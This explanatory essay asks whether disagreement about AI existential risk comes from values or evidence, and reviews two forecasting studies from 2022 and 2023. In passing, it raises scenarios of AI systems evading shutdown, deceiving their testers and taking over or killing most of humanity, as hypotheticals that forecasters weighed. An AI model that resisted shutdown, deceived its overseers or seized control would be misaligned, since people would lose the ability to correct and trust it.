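# Do people disagree about AI risk because of values or because of evidence? The tests and their results

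## What separates a disagreement about values from one about evidence

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. This may be because they have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently, or because they want or fear different things. Research and discussion should narrow a disagreement about evidence but may never resolve one about values.

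Suppose Nora puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and Hugo puts it at 20%. These are the median estimates of two real groups that argued the question for eight weeks in 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Individual estimates vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for such estimates, lists 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and almost 100% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

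Hugo may know something that Nora does not, or they may know the same things but have started from different assumptions about how often new technologies end in disaster. Their estimates may also be biased, Nora's because she badly wants AI to go well or Hugo's because he has built a career on warnings. Or they may mainly disagree about how much danger is too much, in which case the difference between their estimates matters less than it seems to.

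### Credences and verdicts

A *credence* is how probable a person thinks something is, as a number from 0 to 1. Nora's is 0.0012 and Hugo's is 0.20. Philosophers often infer credences from the bets people would make. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave an example about ice on a lake in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). If the longest odds you will offer are 4 to 1 that the ice is thick enough to skate on, you believe it is thick enough four times as strongly as you believe the opposite, which is a credence of 0.8. Jeffrey added that this measure becomes less reliable as the stakes grow, since a person of moderate means might take a bet at $1 and refuse it at $1,000. Bets can't measure credences about human extinction because nobody would be left to collect, so researchers have to rely on the credences people state.

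Two people with the same evidence can also state different probabilities because they interpret the question differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a six-sided die that you know has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer when you are asked how confident you are that a star *will* come up, and four in six is reasonable when you are asked whether one *could*. Two people who know the same things about the die can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of four. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance, rather than randomness, dominates in AI risk, so some of the gap between Nora and Hugo could come from combining two quantities into one number.

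A *prior* is the credence a person holds before a given piece of evidence arrives. The *likelihood ratio* of the evidence is how many times more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, connects them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Nora's odds of catastrophe are about 1 to 832 and Hugo's are 1 to 4, so Hugo's are roughly 208 times higher. To reach Hugo's estimate, Nora would need evidence about 208 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Nearly eight independent findings, each twice as probable if catastrophe is coming, would provide that much evidence.

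Suppose Nora and Hugo both see a new finding and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10. Nora goes from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and Hugo goes from 20% to about 71%. Although they interpret the finding the same way, the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, while the ratio of their odds stays at 208. Anyone who measures convergence has to say whether the relevant gap is the difference in percentage points or the ratio of odds.

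A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event, assuming another has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and considers a question that has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". The two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the starting estimate: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Conditional forecasts can help locate a disagreement. If Nora and Hugo give the same answer to "how likely is catastrophe if AI systems learn to evade shutdown?", they disagree about whether AI systems will learn to do that, or about what happens if they don't.

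A *verdict* is a yes-or-no judgment without a number, such as "this system is too dangerous to release". Anyone who reaches a verdict from a credence needs a view about how high the credence must be.

### Three places where values can enter

The most obvious way values can affect a disagreement about AI risk is by changing how likely someone thinks the risk is. Someone who hopes a conclusion is true may search harder for support or excuse weak arguments for it. This is a mistake by their own standards, because wanting AI to be safe is not evidence that it is.

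Values also enter a verdict in a different way, by setting how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can avoid this. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Nora and Hugo could hold the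 same credence and still return opposite verdicts on "AI is safe" because they differ on how bad a mistake would be, without either of them engaging in wishful thinking.

Policy is the remaining place where values can divide people. Even if they agree on the probability of harm from AI, they still have to weigh lost growth, lives, and the interests of people not yet born, and they can't determine how much each should count by measuring AI systems.

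Jeffrey thought that scientists could avoid making value judgments by reporting probabilities and leaving others to decide what to accept. For example, a scientist's confidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but far too low for children. The scientist can't tell from the hypothesis how the vaccine will be used, so accepting or rejecting the hypothesis once and for all will serve either the doctor or the vet badly, whereas both can use a probability.

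Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of *p* is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. He conceded that his view had serious difficulties: it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it looks nothing like science as we know it, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

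If Jeffrey is right, Nora and Hugo have already done what they should by giving numbers, and how much each of them dreads a mistake has no bearing on those numbers. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas raised the more practical objection that people make judgment calls long before they have a probability to report. I find this harder to answer than Rudner's regress.

Douglas's main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for tumours. US regulators relied heavily on the results. A pathologist reread the female rats' liver slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time, although the slides were the same. The seven panel members could not agree and settled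 the matter by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, which leads to lax regulation, while one who calls them all malignant errs towards needless cost. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses left liver damage visible under the microscope.

Douglas distinguishes this *indirect* role of values, in which a person weighs the consequences of error under uncertainty, from a *direct* role, in which they see something because they want to see it. In reading data, only the direct role is bias. But policymakers who receive the finished probability cannot undo the effect of either role, because they never see the borderline slides. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele later defended Rudner's conclusion on similarly practical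 grounds, but granted that critics were right to fault the original argument.

AI forecasters also have to judge borderline cases, such as whether an AI system that deceives its testers in a contrived laboratory setting counts as a warning or a curiosity. A cautious person and a relaxed one may classify the same result differently, and these differences could add up over many judgments. But borderline cases seem unlikely to explain a factor of 208.

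### When a probability is high enough to act on

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for someone who can pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather, or go unprotected and suffer a loss *L* if the weather comes. With probability *p* of bad weather, going unprotected costs *p* × *L* on average. Protection is therefore worth buying when

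*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

The threshold probability for acting is *C*/*L*. Published estimates put it at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for winter road gritting. On a night when both agree that the chance of frost is 10%, the orchard owner protects the trees and the gritting crew stays at home.

If an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, Nora's expected loss is 1.2 units and Hugo's is 200. When a precaution costs 1 unit, the threshold for acting is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and both of them act. At a cost of 10 units the threshold is 1%, so Hugo acts and Nora does not. At 250 units it is 25%, and neither acts. Their probabilities differ 167-fold in all three cases, but they disagree about policy only when the threshold falls between Nora's 0.12% and Hugo's 20%.

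So far Nora and Hugo have shared a threshold for acting. If Nora's were 0.1% and Hugo's 25%, Nora would want to act and Hugo wouldn't, even though her estimate of the risk is lower. Some real people hold positions close to Nora's or Hugo's. One participant on the low-estimate side of the 2023 project told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that the company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of roughly 10–25% in interviews and kept building AI.

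The weather rule assumes that protection works completely, so we can't use it alone to conclude that the executives have high thresholds. If acting removes only a fraction *r* of the risk, the threshold rises to *C*/(*r* × *L*). If Hugo thinks that a pause by one company would remove a twenty-fifth of the danger, because competitors would carry on, a threshold of 1% becomes 25% and Hugo keeps building. That belief about competitors is factual, so a mismatch between someone's estimate and their policy is evidence about their values only once we know what they think the policy would achieve.

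*C* and *L* depend partly on facts and partly on values. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death and finds that avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even with no weight on future generations. At the same rate per unit of risk, eliminating Nora's 0.12% risk would be worth about $12,000 per person. Someone who counts future generations has a larger *L*, and so a lower threshold, than someone who does not.

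Richardson's rule also assumes that people care only about average costs over many decisions, which is more reasonable for frost than for extinction. An earlier model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) drops that assumption. In it, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use, and society chooses how long to run it. The best choice depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a 33% chance of extinction. At 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction, and at 3 it is 2.4 years, with a 2% chance. The yearly risk is the same in all three cases, so the difference between accepting a 33% chance and a 2% chance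 comes entirely from preferences. Facts can be just as decisive in this model, because if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice at all three coefficients is never to switch the AI on.

### Four explanations and four tests

The gap between Nora and Hugo has four possible sources. They may have different information. They may have different priors, or different *standards of evidence*, meaning rules about which kinds of argument or data may change a belief, and by how much. Their values may bias their credences. Or their values may set their thresholds, in which case they disagree about verdicts and policies. Different thresholds alone cannot explain why one person honestly estimates 0.12% and another 20%, but they can make two people with similar credences sound like opponents.

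Researchers can test whether a disagreement is about values or evidence in four ways. They can let people share their evidence and see whether their estimates converge, ask for conditional forecasts, compare estimates with preferred policies, or measure people's values separately to see whether those values predict the estimates. If values alone or evidence alone explained the disagreement, the tests should give the following results.

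| Explanation | Sharing evidence | Conditional forecasts | Estimates and policies | Measured values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different information | Estimates converge | People agree once they assume the fact that some of them lacked | People with equal estimates want similar policies | No link with estimates |
| Different priors or standards | A gap remains after a full exchange | People agree only if the assumed fact is the one their priors differ on | People with equal estimates want similar policies | No link with estimates |
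| Values that bias credences | A gap remains, and unwelcome evidence moves people less | A gap remains, or moves to another step of the argument | Estimates line up with the policies people already favour | Values predict estimates |
| Values that set thresholds | Estimates can converge while verdicts stay apart | People agree on the probabilities and still differ over what to do | People with equal estimates want different policies | Values predict policies, but not estimates |

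Different priors and biased credences are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both leave people with different estimates after they have shared everything they know, and both can leave them with different conditional forecasts. In either case, a person with a high estimate will tend to want strong measures. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that the theorem ruling out lasting disagreement between rational people applies only if they start from identical priors and know each other's estimates, so persistence alone is a weak sign of either. Rosenberg and colleagues faced this ambiguity when their two groups failed to converge, and named both hard-to-articulate worldviews and motivated thinking as possible reasons. Measuring people's values offers the best chance of separating the two explanations.

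A quick diagnosis of bias can also be wrong. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reviews experiments in which people who believed conspiracy theories talked with an AI that answered their own reasons with evidence. Their belief dropped substantially, and the drop lasted. Psychologists have often attributed such beliefs to a wish to believe, which should make them resistant to facts. A disagreement that survives a general exchange of arguments may therefore still be due to a gap in information, because evidence tailored to each person's reasons may succeed where general arguments fail.

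Conditional forecasts can't distinguish different information from different thresholds, because people should agree on the probabilities in either case. Comparing the policies people support separates the two explanations, provided that people also agree on what the policies would achieve. Different information and different priors predict the same results for policies and measured values, so telling them apart requires people to exchange evidence.

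A correlation between values and estimates has several possible causes besides bias. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may come to care more about safety as a result. People also pick up both values and estimates from friends and colleagues. Values also affect what people read. A person who cares about distant generations is more likely to have spent a month on the arguments about extinction, and could end up with a higher estimate just from what they learned. Finally, people who read borderline evidence cautiously, like Douglas's cautious pathologist, will produce the same correlation without believing something because it is welcome.

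## The 2022 forecasting tournament: little convergence after months of exchange

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether 169 people's estimates of the risks from AI and other dangers would converge when they shared their evidence. It rewarded participants for both accuracy and useful arguments. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times that of the generalists they had been arguing with.

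### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts of things such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The other half were experts, about 30 of them on AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said that about 500 people applied and that research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they didn't think the risks were serious, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers. Karger does not claim that the participants represent experts in general.

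Participants first made their forecasts in private. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams into mixed ones, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation in total.

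Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on short-range questions. The bonuses were to follow a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance and forecasts 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Forecasting 10% or 30% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.17.

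A bonus due in 2100 won't make forecasters work harder today, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described slow feedback as one reason why ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. The organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring* for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers scored them on those predictions. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy itself, and both groups did better than people with no reward. But that experiment used short-range questions, on which superforecasters have a good record. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential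 Risk Persuasion Tournament* that reciprocal scoring could encourage groupthink and discourage people from relying on evidence that is hard to put into words.

### AI compared with other dangers

The tournament counted an event as a *catastrophe* if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as *extinction* if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

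| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear war, higher than for AI, and at 1.8% for biological threats, slightly lower than for AI. They thought AI was much more likely than either to cause extinction, and put nuclear war at 0.074% and biological threats at 0.012%. The biological figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried that discussing engineered diseases in detail could spread dangerous information. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.5%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

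The two groups gave nearly identical answers, around 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, although Karger had thought the experts might be more worried about everything. This is the one danger with a long record of past frequencies, so the agreement is what we should expect if the groups' priors differ where data are scarce. It doesn't rule out bias, since hopes and fears can also influence estimates more when there are no past cases to count.

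People who gave high estimates for one human-made danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. They may believe that civilisation is fragile, or expect AI to make wars and engineered diseases more likely. They may also just be pessimists. Karger said the data could not distinguish pessimism from a belief that the risks are connected.

The two groups differed less in their priorities than in their estimates. When asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they divided $50 billion from scratch, in the survey after the tournament. Because the total was fixed in each question, two people could give the same answer while disagreeing about how much society should spend overall.

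### How far each group moved

Between the private first stage and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The superforecasters moved away from the experts, so the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts' median fell by more.

The ratio of the two groups' odds fell from about 12.7 to 8.1. It would have stayed the same if both groups had interpreted the news in the same way, so they converged somewhat, although most of the gap remained.

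Even this modest movement may not be due to persuasion. Karger suggested that growing public attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts during those months. The change is statistically significant only if participants' forecasts were independent, which is doubtful because they spent the summer arguing in teams. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out, which Karger considered a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though not for the final estimates.

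Some participants did change their minds. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. McCluskey cited the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation to someone who saw no way for an AI to understand cause and effect, and made some headway. McCluskey's own estimate of the chance of extinction from non-human causes rose from 0.01% to 2% after another participant pointed out that an alien invasion would count. The information explanation predicts updates like these.

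Other exchanges made no progress. Karger described experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates of existential risks, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. More facts about AI would not have helped, because the two groups disagreed about what counts as a reason to change a forecast.

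The way a question is asked can also change estimates far more than months of debate. When the organisers surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The organisers then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. In a follow-up that left the rarest events off the list, several people chose the lowest number on offer. At the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how much of the eightfold gap between those two groups came from differences in how they handle small probabilities.

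### Agreement about the near future

The AI experts and the superforecasters were much closer on AI progress than on extinction. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. The organisers also found little difference between the median answers to short-range questions from the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried.

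This counts somewhat against the simplest information explanation, that the experts knew important things about AI that the superforecasters did not. If they had, the two groups' forecasts should have differed most visibly over the next few years, where that knowledge is most useful. The disagreement seems to start at a later step in the argument, over what capable AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%.

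They also disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. In Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments, skeptics noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated tribes who posed no threat. Others replied that an AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing another goal. These are disagreements about facts that no one could check in 2022.

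Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that something like bias explains why participants' forecasts moved so little. They argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

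That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI progress to compound and someone who expects it to level off can agree about 2024 and disagree widely about 2100, as Karger acknowledged in the interview. On the extinction question itself, the groups' relative disagreement was largest at short range. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The 2030 figures are so small that the exact ratio means little, but they hardly suggest that the groups disagreed only about dates too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them.

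### Guessing other people's answers

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what others would say, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. So the superforecasters' continued disagreement with the experts was not due to a failure to notice how worried the experts were.

In both groups, people who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of AI experts at this task put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, and the best fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%. This is weak evidence that the best judges are the least worried, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Also, people who assume others share their opinions will predict superforecasters' answers well if they already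 think like superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk, by contrast, overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

### Did the participants engage enough?

The most obvious objection is that the participants never had a proper argument about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the writer Scott Alexander, who reviewed the results and suspected that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". Even a smart person probably couldn't absorb the topic in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

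McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, had similar complaints. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, and it had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though it continued for nearly three months. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but acknowledged that each team could see only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. On AI extinction, 88 superforecasters and fewer than 30 AI experts gave answers, and McCluskey thought this imbalance created mild peer pressure against the experts' position. If so, conformity may explain some of the fall in the experts' estimate from 6% to 3%.

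Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But people can complain about any study that the participants should have spent longer on it, and Karger thought this one got more engagement than any earlier study of the subject.

The 2023 follow-up tested several of these objections by giving people more time, a single topic, moderators and equal numbers on each side, and most of the gap remained. Finding better-qualified experts would require recruiting differently, and discussion cannot create a reliable reward for being right about 2100.

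### What the resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

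| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' 9.7%, which people often quote alone, is therefore an average over four AI results, not a score for the whole tournament. The AI experts were also surprised, but less so. They had given each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the groups had disagreed more about near-term AI than their similar timelines suggested.

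If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so the true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result. Even a large ratio would favour the experts only on how fast AI improves, not on whether it kills everyone.

The experts' advantage did not extend to other technologies. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may expect more from technology in their own fields, which would explain why the experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

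Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group outperformed a simple rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Because so many of the questions were about subjects other than AI, the check could have missed a link between risk estimates and accuracy on AI questions.

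## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: eight weeks of argument between skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people spend eight weeks debating whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Critics of the 2022 tournament had complained that its participants never had a proper argument about AI. This time the organisers picked 11 people who thought the risk was tiny and 11 who thought it was serious, and gave them moderators, reading and regular calls. By the end, the two sides still disagreed sharply about the risk.

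In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, often with a neutral umpire to hold them to it.

### Who took part and what they did

The 11 *skeptics* came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% and impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 *concerned* participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, recommended the first candidates, and the organisers then searched more widely.

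The labels "skeptic" and "concerned" are rough. Many skeptics described themselves as concerned about AI, and the groups' initial estimates nearly overlapped, with the most worried skeptic at 3% and the least worried concerned participant at 4%.

Participants posted forecasts and explanations on an online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the discussion turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

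As extra work, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could transform the world this century. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The organisers paid everyone by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer unpaid. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. If the skeptics had doubted AI risk mainly because they didn't know the case for it, this work should have shifted their views.

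### How far the estimates moved, and why

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell by a little over a third, from 333 to 208. In the 2022 tournament, the ratio between AI experts and superforecasters had fallen by almost the same proportion, from 12.7 to 8.1, so the more intensive format doesn't seem to have produced much more convergence.

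Even this overstates what the debate achieved. In a group of 11, the median is one person's estimate. The concerned participant in the middle went from 25% to 20% because people had taken AI risk more seriously than expected in the preceding months, when GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public were starting to respond. If that person had not moved, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

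Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Rosenberg and colleagues put three of the six changes down to policy responses:

| Change in estimate | Reason given |
|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | Growing public awareness, which made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% to 20% | A more serious reaction to AI risk than expected |
| 21% to 18% | Further thought about regulation |
| 65% to 55% | More weight on AI taking over without killing everyone |
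| 22.9% to 17.5% | Evidence that early humans were less deadly to related species than assumed |
| 4% to 2.4% | None |

The person who went from 21% to 18% cited thinking harder about regulation, which the debate may have prompted. The first two people were more clearly reacting to the outside world, and they account for 35 of the 55 percentage points by which the six estimates fell. The participant who went from 65% to 55% credited discussions on the forum and the quick forecasting exercises.

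Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose. One skeptic almost tripled an estimate of 0.4% after thinking about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control over humans without yet being clearly superior. Another raised an estimate after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died later, then lowered it again after working out that the definition's economic threshold implied the death of about 85% of humanity.

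A third skeptic, who had started at one in 100 million, thought there was an even chance that events over the next seven years would change the estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The skeptic realized that the current estimate was therefore too low, and multiplied it by ten, then later by ten again with "very little in the way of logic". These were real changes of mind, but going from one in 100 million to one in a million barely narrows the gap in percentage points between the skeptics and the concerned experts.

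Opponents in adversarial collaborations often finish without clearly changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly argued about existing evidence, which gave them less reason to change their minds.

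### Four hypotheses, none of them about values

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough to understand each other's arguments. If so, good discussion should bring their estimates together. The second was that they expected different things from AI by 2030, in which case they should agree about the risk once both assumed the same near-term development. The third was that they differed about the longer run, so their answers to questions about 2030 would differ little. The fourth was that they also disagreed about matters beyond AI, such as how far to trust theoretical arguments or how resilient humanity is. They could then agree about most AI developments and still disagree about the risk.

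The evidence went against the first explanation. The gap remained even though participants had plenty of time and each side could summarise the other's main arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and because people can list someone's arguments without understanding them well. The second explanation accounted for little of the gap, since learning the answer to one of the best questions about 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of it. Most of the evidence supported the third and fourth explanations.

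The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, is hard to refute because it could cover almost any disagreement that the other three don't explain, including disagreement caused by bias. A skeptic who gave a low estimate because they wanted AI to go well, or a concerned participant who gave a high one out of loyalty to a cause, would have produced the same results as someone who honestly distrusted theory. The organisers didn't design a test to distinguish these cases.

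### What happens when the question changes

The two sides disagreed about whether AI would kill most of humanity, as well as whether it could reach the last few people in remote places. To separate the two questions, the organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

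At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. It comprised extinction caused by AI or by people using it, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and a world in which people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
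|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 208 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 47 |
| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 6.5 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.6 |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement shrinks over longer horizons and broader outcomes. Which change narrows the gap more depends on how you measure it. In percentage points, the gap by 2100 is larger for the broader outcomes than for existential catastrophe, and it shrinks only when the horizon extends to 1,000 years. In odds, most of the narrowing comes from the broader outcomes. Including less extreme disasters lowers the ratio between the two groups' odds from 208 to 6.5, and extending the horizon to 1,000 years lowers it to 1.6.

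The two groups may also fear different things, despite their similar totals. Before 2100, the concerned group's largest worry on the list was AI deliberately causing extinction, at 12%, against 0.02% for the skeptics. The skeptics' largest worry was people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, at 4%, twice the concerned group's figure. The organisers did not ask which of the bad outcomes people expected after 2100, so the 30% and the 40% could refer to different futures.

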